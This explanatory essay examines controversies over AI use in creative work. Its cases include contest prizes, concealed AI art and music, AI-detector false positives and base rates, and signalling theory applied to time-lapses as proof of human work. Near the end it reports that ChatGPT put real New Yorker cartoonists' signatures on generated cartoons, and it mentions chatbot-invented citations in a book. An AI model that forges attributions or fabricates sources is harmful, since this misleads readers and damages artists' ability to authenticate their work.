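In August 2022, Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop game company, won first place and $300 in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of robed figures in a vast hall. He had made it in Midjourney using hundreds of prompts, then edited it and printed it on canvas. The entry named its creator as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but the two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program. After Allen posted about the win online, artists accused him of cheating. Both judges said they would have chosen the picture even if they had known it was made with AI, and the fair let the prize stand.

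Four years later, photographers protested when a photograph with extensive AI editing won first place at another state fair, according to gen-ai.news' *Photographers Outraged After Heavily AI-Edited Image Wins State Fair Photo Competition* (2026). The organisers promised new rules for the following year.

The German photographer Boris Eldagsen used DALL-E 2 to make *The Electrician*, which won the creative category of the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards' open competition. Eldagsen turned down the prize, saying that he had entered the image to test whether competitions "are prepared for AI images", and concluding, "They are not", as Nordot reports. The organisers replied that they had known of some AI involvement before they announced the winner, and accused Eldagsen of misleading them. A year later, the Palmer Gallery in London showed Eldagsen's work in an exhibition about art and AI.

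Contest organisers have also disqualified human work. Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo that seemed to have no head or neck in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. Scientific American reports that the judges chose it as one of their winners and it won the public vote before the organisers disqualified it. The problem was that it broke the category's rules, not that a machine had beaten people. Some of the anger at AI entries in photography contests is probably also about broken rules.

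Those rules are often vague. In April 2026, the lens maker Tokina withdrew a contest winner and apologised after Reddit users claimed that AI had generated it. The image contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add. But according to PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026), the watermark could appear on either a fully generated picture or a photograph heavily altered with Google's editing tools. One Reddit user suggested that the photographer might only have replaced the clouds, removed an object or enlarged the file.

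Greis (2026), in *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?*, points out that many bans do not distinguish noise reduction, which cleans up grainy areas, from generative fill, which invents part of the scene. A general ban on manipulation would be too broad, because photographers have always manipulated pictures. TechRadar's *We do not view AI-generated images as photographs* gives the example of an 1859 street scene that Camille Silvy assembled from four negatives.

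### Hiding the AI

Jos Avery built an Instagram following with black-and-white portraits and told followers they were taken with a Nikon D810, according to Nayyar's *Viral "Photographer" Reveals His Images Were AI-Generated* (2023). In February 2023, Avery admitted that Midjourney had generated them. Avery defended the work by pointing to the effort involved. PetaPixel's *Popular Instagram Photographer Revealed as AI Fraud* (2023) reports that nearly 180 posts took about 14,000 generated images, plus editing in Lightroom and Photoshop. This defence responds to the view that AI pictures are effortless, but it doesn't address the deception of followers who believed the people in the portraits existed.

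The Velvet Sundown, a rock band that appeared on Spotify in June 2025, had no traceable members and no record of concerts. Listeners and journalists suspected that the band was AI-generated, and a man who claimed to speak for it gave interviews before admitting that he was an impostor. In early July, the band's Spotify profile changed to describe it as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction". By then the band had more than a million monthly listeners. Spotify did not require artists to label AI music, and people disagreed about whether streaming services should have told listeners sooner.

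In May 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a self-published fantasy romance by Lena McDonald, found a chatbot's reply in the middle of a chapter. According to the reply, the passage now matched the style of J. Bree, a living author in the same genre. McDonald removed the reply from the ebook and apologised, explaining that she had used AI to help edit the book because she could not afford a professional editor. Readers objected that she had not told them about the AI and that she had apparently used it to imitate another writer. A disclosure at the front of the book would have addressed the first objection but could easily have made the second worse.

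In November 2026, one photographer accused another of putting AI-generated images of Whitehaven, a harbour town in north-west England, in a portfolio of supposedly real photographs, according to gen-ai.news' *Photographer Exposes AI-Generated Images in Another Photographer's Portfolio* (2026), a summary of reporting by PetaPixel. The summary names neither photographer and includes no reply, so this remains an accusation. If it is true, the images could mislead clients as well as disappoint viewers, because clients use a portfolio to judge whether a photographer can do a job, and AI-generated images are no evidence of skill in photography.

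### Galleries and auction houses

In summer 2026, the Belfast Exposed photography gallery showed AI images by Johnny Sheridan, one of nine recent Ulster University graduates in a group exhibition. Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026) lists the planned dates as 4 June to 23 July. Sheridan's series *Galatea* includes a green-haired woman in a yellow jumpsuit lying in a foam-lined box while a man looks down at her. Sheridan, a former psychologist, said the images dealt with misogyny and with fears about AI, including its effect on jobs.

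May (2026) reports in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* that the exhibition divided artists and led to calls for a boycott. The gallery issued a statement on 22 July, the day before the exhibition was due to close, and planned a public discussion for 30 July. Its chief executive, Deirdre Robb, wanted people to consider the issues "thoughtfully rather than through polarised debate", according to Belfast Exposed's *AI, Art & Society* (2026). The announced panel was a chair, two politicians, Robb and the director of the degree programme that Sheridan had taken. Two of the five arguably had a stake in defending the exhibition.

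Sheridan said that making the images took "far more than pressing a button". In Digital Camera World's *It took far more than pressing a button*, a photographer agreed that repeatedly directing an AI towards an imagined picture is a form of creativity, but still wanted generative AI to disappear.

Artists in Belfast were already worried about losing work to AI. Seven months earlier, the Vault artists' collective had banned AI-generated work from its Christmas market, arguing that AI cannibalises the work of low-paid artists (The Star, *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market*, 2025). A photographer who thinks AI is taking commissions may see a generated image in a photography gallery as taking wall space too.

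Other AI exhibitions have caused much less trouble. *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits* (May, 2026) describes a commission by Es Devlin, an established artist and stage designer, that put AI-generated images in one of Britain's best-known galleries. *The world's first AI art museum probably isn't what you would expect* (Foley, 2026) covers Dataland, a museum devoted entirely to AI art. Visitors to Dataland have chosen to see AI work, and its space would not otherwise have gone to a photographer. Devlin's reputation may also have reassured people that an artist was in charge. These explanations are guesses, but a whole museum of AI art caused less anger than one graduate's series, so the amount of AI clearly didn't determine the reaction.

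People sometimes object to AI images in an exhibition even when the work criticises AI. One artist in a Sheffield exhibition asked AI models for pictures of UFOs and kept getting the same smooth metal saucers, which shows how much old popular culture the models have absorbed. Some critics still objected to having AI images in the gallery, and even to one on the poster, according to Sheffield Hallam University's *In the AI of the Beholder*. They were partly concerned about intellectual property and the livelihoods of photographers and illustrators, and those concerns can extend to art that criticises AI because it still uses the model.

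In February 2025, Christie's announced *Augmented Intelligence*, an auction of art made with AI. More than 3,800 people signed an open letter calling for it to be cancelled, according to Dunne's *Christie's upcoming AI art auction causes outrage among thousands*. They objected that many of the works came from models trained on copyrighted art without a licence. Christie's was open about the use of AI. *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2025) describes one lot, an oil painting that a robot extended with each bid. The auction went ahead and made about $729,000, more than the $600,000 Christie's had expected.

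### Selling with AI

In January 2024, Wizards of the Coast posted an advertisement for *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game known for its painted illustrations. The advertisement showed real cards in front of a steampunk laboratory, and fans suspected AI because they noticed malformed details in the background. The company insisted that people had made the picture, then admitted a few days later that an outside supplier had used some AI components in the background. Weeks earlier, the company had told artists not to use AI for its games. Dave Rapoza, a well-known illustrator, announced that he would stop working for the company.

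The French video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* involved even less AI. Its developer, Sandfall Interactive, used some AI-generated textures (the images that cover surfaces in a game) as placeholders. A few remained when the game came out in April 2025, and the studio replaced them within days. In December, the Indie Game Awards named it game of the year and best debut, then withdrew both prizes because the awards' rules banned generative AI and the studio had said during the entry process that it hadn't used any. The larger Game Awards, held a week before that ceremony, had also named it game of the year, and it kept that prize.

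In May 2026, the New York dealer James Danziger was criticised for an AI-colourised version of Ansel Adams's 1941 photograph *Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico*. Stoilas (2026) reports in *Bad moon rising* that Adams's estate accused Danziger of using an unauthorised image to promote a business that would colourise other artists' work. The AI had added only colour, and the gallery did not present the image as an original print. But Adams could not give permission, and the black-and-white tones are much of what people admire in the photograph. The estate might have been just as angry if a person had coloured it by hand without permission.

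An advertisement's intended customers also matter. The Phoblographer looked into a claim that the camera retailer MPB and the photography site Fstoppers had used an AI image in an advertisement aimed at photographers. Whether or not the claim is true, The Phoblographer's objection is understandable, because an advertiser who does this replaces a photographer with AI while asking other photographers for money.

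### What disclosure prevents

| Dispute | What people knew about the AI at first | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's state fair prize | The entry named Midjourney, but the judges didn't recognise it | Unfair competition | Allen kept the prize |
| *The Electrician* | The two sides disagree about how much the organisers knew | Unfair competition and deception | Eldagsen refused the prize |
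| The Velvet Sundown | Nothing official | Concealment | The profile admitted AI use |
| *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* | Nothing | Concealment and imitation | McDonald apologised and edited the book |
| Sheridan's *Galatea* | The gallery and Sheridan openly defended the use of AI | An institution's endorsement | Boycott calls and a public discussion |
| Christie's auction | The auction was explicitly about AI | Training without consent | The sale beat expectations |
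| *Magic* advertisement | The company denied using AI | Deception and a broken promise | The company admitted it and lost an illustrator |
| *Clair Obscur* | The studio told one awards body that it had used none | A broken contest rule | It lost two prizes |

Disclosure didn't prevent anger in Belfast or at Christie's. Carl De Keyzer, a Belgian documentary photographer, also lost admirers over AI images of Russia that he openly presented as AI, according to The Click's *A photographer created 'fake' images of Russia* (2024). He made them after the invasion of Ukraine ruined a planned trip. Disclosing the use of AI confirmed that he hadn't witnessed what the images showed, and people value documentary photographs partly because the photographer was there.

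Disclosure does prevent accusations of lying, which often do the most lasting damage. Christie's had disclosed the use of AI, so its critics could not say it had tricked anyone. Wizards of the Coast's false statement about an advertisement gave people who had never cared about the ad's background a reason to doubt the company's other statements.

A disclosure also has to use words that people understand. Allen's entry was technically honest, but a judge in 2022 could have taken "Midjourney" for an ordinary editing program. "I generated this image with AI and then edited it" would have been clearer.

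In experiments, telling readers that a story was made with AI lowers its rating by a few percent, and this loss is almost certain. Staying silent usually has no consequences, but exposure can end a career. An author who thinks exposure is unlikely may therefore say nothing, even though most readers would want to know. Public scandals could make such authors more honest, or only more careful to remove evidence such as a chatbot's replies.

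### Small uses and complete generation

People sometimes react to a few AI-generated textures as strongly as to an entirely generated picture. *Clair Obscur* lost its prizes over a small use of AI because the rule allowed none. The *Magic* advertisement also used only a little AI, but the company had promised not to. Without that promise, the advertisement would probably have attracted little notice.

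Where nobody has made a commitment, the amount of AI used may matter more. YouGov's respondents were far more tolerant of AI subtitles than of AI actors. Many small uses also go unnoticed because they aren't visible in the finished work. The small uses that become scandals are therefore unusual, because somebody both discovered them and had a reason to care.

The Tokina case shows that small uses of AI are also hard for outsiders to judge. If photographers can't tell whether a winner replaced the clouds or generated the whole scene, they may react as if all of it was generated. If the contest allows such edits, a contestant can avoid that reaction by explaining the edit when entering.

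### Sales, audiences and awards

These disputes affected awards more often than sales. Tokina, the Indie Game Awards and the 1839 Awards all took back prizes. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British edition over concerns that it contained AI-generated text. The author, Mia Ballard, denied writing it with AI and said that an acquaintance who had worked on an earlier, self-published version had used AI.

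Cases in which customers clearly rejected a work because of AI are harder to find. *Clair Obscur*, the clearest example here of a work that did well despite known AI use, had sold about five million copies by October 2025. But all of those sales came before the dispute over the Indie Game Awards, when few buyers would have heard about the textures. The figure shows that a little AI didn't spoil the game for players, but not how many would have bought a game with AI advertised on the box.

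The Velvet Sundown's audience grew while people were arguing about whether the band existed. Spotify counts anyone who has played an artist in the past 28 days as a monthly listener, so someone who played half a song out of curiosity counts the same as a fan. News coverage probably brought in many of the band's listeners. A better measure would be how many people kept listening months later.

The Christie's auction provides better evidence because bidders knew they were buying AI art and paid with their own money. However, an auction needs only a few enthusiastic bidders for each lot, and most of the 3,800 people who signed the protest letter were not potential buyers. The result shows that a small market of willing buyers can survive a large protest, but not that the average gallery visitor wants an AI picture at home.

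The photographer Jack Davison said that commercial clients increasingly asked whether he could use AI to replace backgrounds, animate still pictures or plan shoots, but that using it was a line he would not cross (Schonauer, 2026, *State of the Art*). A photographer who refuses such requests loses work, but these refusals get less news coverage than withdrawn prizes because they go unreported unless the photographer mentions them.

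### Why the news and online comments mislead

Journalists report disputes, so a collection of news stories leaves out the many times people used AI and nobody objected. Suppose that in one year galleries openly show AI work 2,000 times, 20 artists are caught hiding their use of AI, and ten cases of each kind cause a dispute. Disputes would follow 0.5% of the open exhibitions and 50% of the exposures, but a newspaper reader would see ten disputes of each kind and might conclude that disclosure makes no difference.

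The news also leaves out cases where people successfully hide their use of AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a detector to find undisclosed AI text in more than 5,000 self-published novels, and very few of those can have caused a public dispute. McDonald became known because one AI reply was left in the book, not because it relied unusually heavily on AI.

Online comments overrepresent people with strong opinions. Similarly, a petition against an auction counts only the people who object, and people who find an AI picture pleasant have little reason to write about it. In a March 2026 discussion among artists, ArtHelper's *Art Debates* (2026), many commenters wanted AI images kept out of galleries. One participant who used AI for source material still thought that purely AI work did not belong in a show with human art. Artists have more to lose than most people, so their opinions are important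 evidence about the profession but a poor guide to what the public thinks. Pew's random sample of American adults was much more evenly divided about AI paintings.

Online comments about an AI-made advertisement can differ sharply from its test scores, as they did for Coca-Cola's 2024 Christmas advertisement. The company used AI to remake its well-known film of red lorries driving through the snow, and included a small caption about the AI. Artists and many other people mocked it online as soulless. System1, a company that tests advertisements on samples of consumers, gave it the highest possible score. Some of those viewers may have missed the caption, so the score is better evidence that they enjoyed the film than that they accepted the use of AI. Coca-Cola released another AI Christmas advertisement the following year.

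## Human creators wrongly accused of using AI

People who hide their use of AI make honest creators harder to believe. A creator's denial proves little, because someone who secretly used AI would deny it too. In a plagiarism dispute, the accuser can produce the passage that was copied. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, which nobody can check against a source. In practice, accused creators often have to prove that they didn't use AI.

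In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the teenagers who reported a false accusation may have used AI and not admitted it, but probably not all of them did.

### A painting, a YouTube channel and a prize-winning story

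On 27 December 2022, Ben Moran, a digital illustrator in Vietnam, posted the painting *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. Moderators removed it under their rule against AI art and banned Moran. According to Artnet News, Moran was lead artist at Kart Studio and had made the picture in Photoshop from a colleague's draft, as a book-cover commission for the studio.

Moran offered to show the moderators the process or the Photoshop file, VICE reports. One moderator replied, "I don't believe you", and then said it didn't matter whether Moran had painted the picture, because the design looked so obviously like AI. In the same reply, which appears in Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*, the moderator advised Moran to "find a different style". The Photoshop file might have shown that Moran wasn't lying, but it could not have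 overcome the objection that the picture looked like AI art, which applied even if a human had painted it. Other artists reposted the picture in protest, but Moran heard nothing more from the moderators.

By 2026, accusations like this had become routine for some creators. In *Not Everything is AI Art*, posted on 25 October 2026, the American musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan writes that every video on the channel in the past couple of years had drawn complaints about AI artwork, often within minutes. People also complained about an Instagram teaser because of its font. Jordan could not remember using AI artwork on purpose, but admitted that a couple of licensed AI images had slipped through, so some of the accusers may have been right about those images.

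The accusations also affected Steve, an illustrator Jordan had hired. Jordan sent Steve audio from a police body camera and asked for a page in the style of an action comic. Jordan then coloured parts of the page, separated it into layers and animated it. Viewers called the result AI, so Jordan left Steve's full name out of the credits in case the claim damaged Steve's reputation.

The writer in the best-documented recent case is Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, whose story *The Serpent in the Grove* was a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In May, critics claimed that AI had written it, which Nazir denied. The magazine Granta asked the chatbot Claude to assess the story, according to Global Voices (2026). One of the prize's judges, the Jamaican author Sharma Taylor, was also accused of using AI to write the blurb praising the story.

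The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all the regional winners about how they had worked. Brittle Paper (2026) reports that it also examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and cleared them all on 22 June. Nazir won the overall prize in July. The Foundation had an interest in clearing its own winners, and drafts can't rule out every use of AI, but its evidence was much better than the published story alone.

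Jerry Falade, a debut novelist, lost a $2 million publishing deal in 2026 after similar allegations, according to the OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), whose summary of the case is AI-generated. Falade denies using AI and alleges racial bias. The agent and publishers said they could not verify where the manuscript came from. If that was their reason, Falade lost the deal for being unable to rule out AI use, without anyone having to prove it.

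### The signs people cite, and how they conflict

In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons people give in everyday life for calling a text AI-generated. They collected 74 surveys from high school students and undergraduates in Vermont between June and October 2026. Many students filled in one survey before a workshop and another after it, so as few as 44 people may have taken part.

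The researchers also collected 11,882 tags that editors of English Wikipedia placed on pages they believed contained AI text, from October 2024 to September 2026. Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of them. Three coders recorded the features mentioned in each reason, and the team sorted these into features of the text, its content, the author's behaviour, vague impressions ("vibes") and outside resources, such as Wikipedia's own list of signs of AI writing.

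Over 90% of the students felt they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. But they disagreed about the signs, and some contradicted themselves.

| What people judged | Suggests AI to some | Suggests AI to others |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Flowery or advanced | Plain or bland |
| Sentences | Long and descriptive | Short and punchy |
| Mistakes | Strange grammar and errors | No errors at all |
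| Manner | Too friendly | Too formal |
| Opinion | Neutral and unemotional (students) | Promotional or opinionated (Wikipedia editors) |

The last row makes sense because students expect friends to show some feeling in a conversation, while Wikipedia editors expect an encyclopaedia to be neutral. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting rather than to a fixed set of features. That would explain why so many answers contained words such as "too" and "overly". It also suggests that human writers can attract suspicion just by being more polite or careful than the setting requires.

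The researchers did not test whether the accusations were correct, so the contradictions don't show that the accusers were usually wrong. Some of the signs are also much more reliable than others. Plenty of people write flowery sentences, but a citation to a source that doesn't exist, or a chatbot's formatting code left in a page, is hard to explain innocently.

Wikipedia editors became less likely to explain why they had tagged a page as suspected AI text. In January and February 2026, between 63% and 78% of tags came with a reason of at least four words. By August and September, only 20% to 26% did. From July onward, more than half of the reasons cited a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text, often without mentioning anything about the page itself. The noticeboard may contain a fuller discussion, and three editors placed about 70% of all the tags, so these numbers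 partly reflect their habits. Still, an author can answer a specific complaint about a sentence more easily than a link to other editors' suspicions.

Accusing someone of using AI can also be a way to win an argument. The survey included an exchange about whether it is ever acceptable to cut off contact with someone without explanation. One person gave a measured answer, and the other replied, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the dashes or the lack of a clear opinion prompted the reply. Others thought the accuser just wanted to dismiss an unwelcome point.

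### How often a detector's flag is right

A detector at least applies the same test to everyone. But the chance that a flagged text is AI-written depends both on the detector and on how common AI writing is among the texts checked.

Bestvater and colleagues report that Open Pangram, the AI detector in Pew's study of the web, flagged between 1.04% and 1.09% of .com pages in samples from before ChatGPT's release. It therefore probably flags about 1% of human texts by mistake.

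Suppose a magazine runs this detector on 10,000 submissions, and assume for this example that it catches 95% of the AI-written ones.

| | If 10% of submissions are AI-written | If 1% of submissions are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written submissions | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written and flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Human-written submissions | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Human-written but flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flagged texts that are AI-written | 950 of 1,040, or about 91% | 95 of 194, or about 49% |

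The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has so few AI texts that wrongly flagged human texts outnumber correctly flagged AI texts. In general, if *p* is the share of submissions that are AI-written, *c* the share of AI-written submissions the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, the chance that a flag is right is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The assumed 95% catch rate may be too high for text that AI has only edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's detector missed about 13% of such texts and GPTZero's missed about 38%. At GPTZero's 62% catch rate, the two results in the table would fall to about 87% and 39%.

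The false positive rate matters far more when AI texts are rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 instead of one in 100, a flag would be right about 91% of the time even when only 1% of submissions were AI-written. Some commercial detectors may be that accurate. Bestvater and colleagues note that Pangram's paid detector flagged far fewer of the same kind of pre-ChatGPT pages than the free one did. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, though a detector with a 1% false positive rate would also pass that test about 13% of the time.

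A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written stories would still affect many writers in a large competition. The Commonwealth prize received more than 7,800 stories. If people had written all of them, the detector would have flagged about 78. These errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly among writers, because a detector that wrongly flags one story may well flag the same writer's next story in the same style.

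### Non-native writers, in 2023 and since

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that AI detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. According to Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*, the researchers tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and almost none of the American ones.

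The likely reason was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next word in a text. Learners with a limited vocabulary tend to write more predictably, and so do chatbots. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the researchers tested this explanation. When they had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, so a learner who had written every word could look more human by using AI. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

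These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern a small set of essays and the detectors of early 2023. The best commercial detectors of 2026 do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Among people who applied before ChatGPT was released, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram for 0.3%. The study found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. However, so few applicants were wrongly flagged that a small difference would be hard to see, and people who apply to such a programme usually write English well.

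Results for freely available detectors are much less reassuring. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most were more likely to flag essays by students who were still learning English, though the effect was both statistically clear and sizeable in only four. Non-White learners fared worse than White learners. Three of the largest gaps came from inaccurate detectors, including two that did worse than chance at separating human essays from AI ones. The most accurate detector, Desklib, gave learners and other students almost identical average scores.

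Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, found even larger differences between detectors. They used academic manuscripts by non-native writers and versions corrected by professional editors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing reduced the rate for one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised it for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Hiring an editor could therefore make a researcher more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector a journal uses. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it doesn't show whether false positives are less common on native writing.

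Bias against non-native writers therefore depends on the detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) similarly reports that carefully developed detectors can avoid it, but that accuracy drops sharply on short texts. An editor who checks a paragraph with the first free detector they find could still repeat the mistakes of 2023.

### Formal writers and artists with a popular style

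Detectors can also wrongly flag native speakers who write formally, because conventional prose is predictable too. According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), even detectors trained on examples of human and AI text respond largely to how typical the writing is. Developers can't easily remove the resulting bias, because the detectors rely on that same typicality to identify AI text.

Some autistic writers believe their writing is more likely to be mistaken for AI. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor who was accused over emails and a student who thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. To test the belief, they ran an OpenAI detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. The difference is small, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted. The result gives the writers' belief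 some support, but a 2019 detector is a poor guide to current ones.

Razmi Farook, who heads the Commonwealth Foundation, fears for a different group: writers from places such as Kingston or Kolkata. In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*, Farook argued that these writers attract suspicion because their work is unfamiliar, and must now prove their "very humanity". This fits human accusers, who react to writing that doesn't match their expectations, better than it fits detectors, which should be less likely to flag startling prose because it is less predictable. A writer whose prose is conventional enough to trigger a detector can therefore also be suspected by readers who find the work unusual.

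Artists are most at risk of false accusations if they work in a style that image generators often produce. The generators learned from existing pictures, so a polished style that was already popular online may now look like AI to many viewers. Moran seems to have had this problem within months of the first public image generators. Detection software is also less likely to clear an artist than a writer, because most ready-made image detectors do little better than guessing on recent AI pictures.

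Accusers usually risk nothing and can write a comment in seconds, while Nazir had to wait a month for the Foundation to examine private drafts and notes. Creators who keep time-lapses or layered files can offer them as evidence, though Moran's offer of a file made no difference. Others change how they write or draw, as the moderator told Moran to do.

### Accusations that were right

Accusations also expose real deception, which is common. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of the applicants they studied in the 2025 admissions cycle had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero judged to be mainly AI-written. The programme banned this, and applicants had signed a statement that they had not done it. If readers never voiced suspicions, honest applicants would have to compete with people who could break the rules without risk.

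Experienced readers' suspicions are better than chance, but not reliable enough to act on alone. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. GPTZero's labels matched 68% of the officers' judgements that an essay was more likely AI than human, and 70% of their judgements that it was more likely human. These figures imply that the officers caught roughly 71% of the AI essays and wrongly suspected about a third of the human ones. At those rates, if only one essay in ten were AI-written, about four in five of their suspicions would be wrong. These calculations count even a slight leaning towards AI as a suspicion, so the officers' firmest judgements may be more reliable.

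In May 2026, readers also discovered that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained citations invented by a chatbot, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* after online accusations, but the author's account of that book illustrates that evidence about a text doesn't always show who is responsible for it.

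Anyone could check Rosenbaum's invented citations and the chatbot reply in *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*. An accuser with evidence like that can publish it. Someone who has only noticed a suspicious style could first ask the creator or the publisher privately. An honest creator can then explain before strangers join in, and a publisher can still investigate a dishonest one.

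## Recordings and drafts as proof of human work

Creators who expect suspicion can keep process evidence, a record of the work being made, such as a time-lapse, sketches, layered files or saved drafts. In *Frequent A.I Questions*, comic artist David Revoy reports recording every step of the process because of constant accusations of using AI. The accusations continued despite the published time-lapses, and Revoy collected dozens of these comments in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (2026). A genuine recording can fail to convince viewers because they also consider how easily someone else could have faked it.

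### When a proof separates honest people from pretenders

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in hiring. Employers can't see in advance how productive applicants will be, so they look at things such as education. Spence pointed out that education can distinguish good applicants from bad ones only if getting it is less of a burden for the good ones. This burden includes time and stress as well as money. If it were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

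A proof of human work is a costly signal if being believed is worth the trouble of producing it for honest creators but not for pretenders. This holds even if producing it is very little trouble for an honest creator.

Suppose a painter earns an extra $100 in future commissions if people believe they made their own work. Recording the work costs an honest painter $5. Faking a recording costs a painter who didn't make the work $150, because they have to hire someone to paint the picture. Then new software cuts the cost of faking to $10.

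| | Honest painter | Pretender, before the software | Pretender, after the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being believed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the recording | 5 | 150 | 10 |
| Net gain | 95 | −50 | 90 |

Before the software was available, a pretender would lose 50 by faking a recording, so clients could trust anyone who had one. With the software, faking is profitable. Clients who still trust recordings will therefore trust pretenders too, while clients who know about the software will doubt even an honest painter's genuine recording.

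In Spence's example of a signal, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, so enough education raises a worker's pay by 1. Getting *y* units costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the second group gets the education and bears its cost, which separates the groups.

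An employer learns nothing new by raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units, and the more productive workers bear the whole extra burden. Audiences can burden artists just as needlessly by demanding footage from a second camera when a screen recording would have been enough.

Honest people can end up worse off than if nobody used the signal. At a requirement of 1.5 units, the more productive workers keep 2 − 0.75, or 1.25. Without the signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, which is 1.75 if a quarter of the workers are in the less productive group. By analogy, if pretenders are rare, honest artists may lose more by constantly proving themselves than from their clients' vague distrust.

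Spence distinguished signals from "indices", features that people can't choose to change, such as age. Art published before 2022 now works rather like an index, because an artist who started in 2024 can never have any. Revoy can point to a 2014 video of a painting in progress, made years before image generators reached the public. The video shows that Revoy's skill didn't come from a generator, though it doesn't prove that this year's comic is handmade.

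### Signatures that a chatbot adds

A signature is one of the easiest ways for an artist to show authorship. Brendan Loper, who signs his *New Yorker* cartoons "BLOPER", called it "the certificate of authenticity" in an interview with Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, which The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists' Styles* (2026) quotes.

In August 2026, a cartoon of the singer Dolly Parton entering heaven arm in arm with the actor Tim Curry went viral with Loper's signature on it, but Loper hadn't drawn it. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026) reports that a Parton fan had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook. Loper's twin brother got in touch about it first, and then strangers sent emails, many asking whether the cartoon was real.

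Deck documented the signatures of more than 15 *New Yorker* cartoonists on ChatGPT's images. After Deck told OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for *New Yorker*-style cartoons, but it still put real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons.

Copying a signature was never difficult, and a reader of The Daily Cartoonist commented that a photocopier can do it too. But someone who uses a photocopier to fake a signature does so on purpose and may worry about the legal consequences. The Parton fan seems to have asked only for a style, so ChatGPT may have produced a convincing forgery for someone who didn't want to deceive anyone. A signature no longer separates real cartoons from fake ones when people can get a false one without effort or guilt.

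Artists lose from this even if nobody is trying to impersonate them. A signature authenticates their work and gives it value, as The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* points out. Viewers can still check a cartoon against the artist's or magazine's website, but that takes more effort than glancing at the signature, and most people who shared the Parton cartoon presumably didn't check.

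### Time-lapses, sketches, layers and originals

Several painting apps can record the canvas as an artist works and produce a short, sped-up video. Procreate, a popular iPad app, does this by default, so an honest user needs almost no extra effort to make the recording. The people who check it, usually clients or commenters, can see the picture develop from a blank canvas, including the artist's changes of mind.

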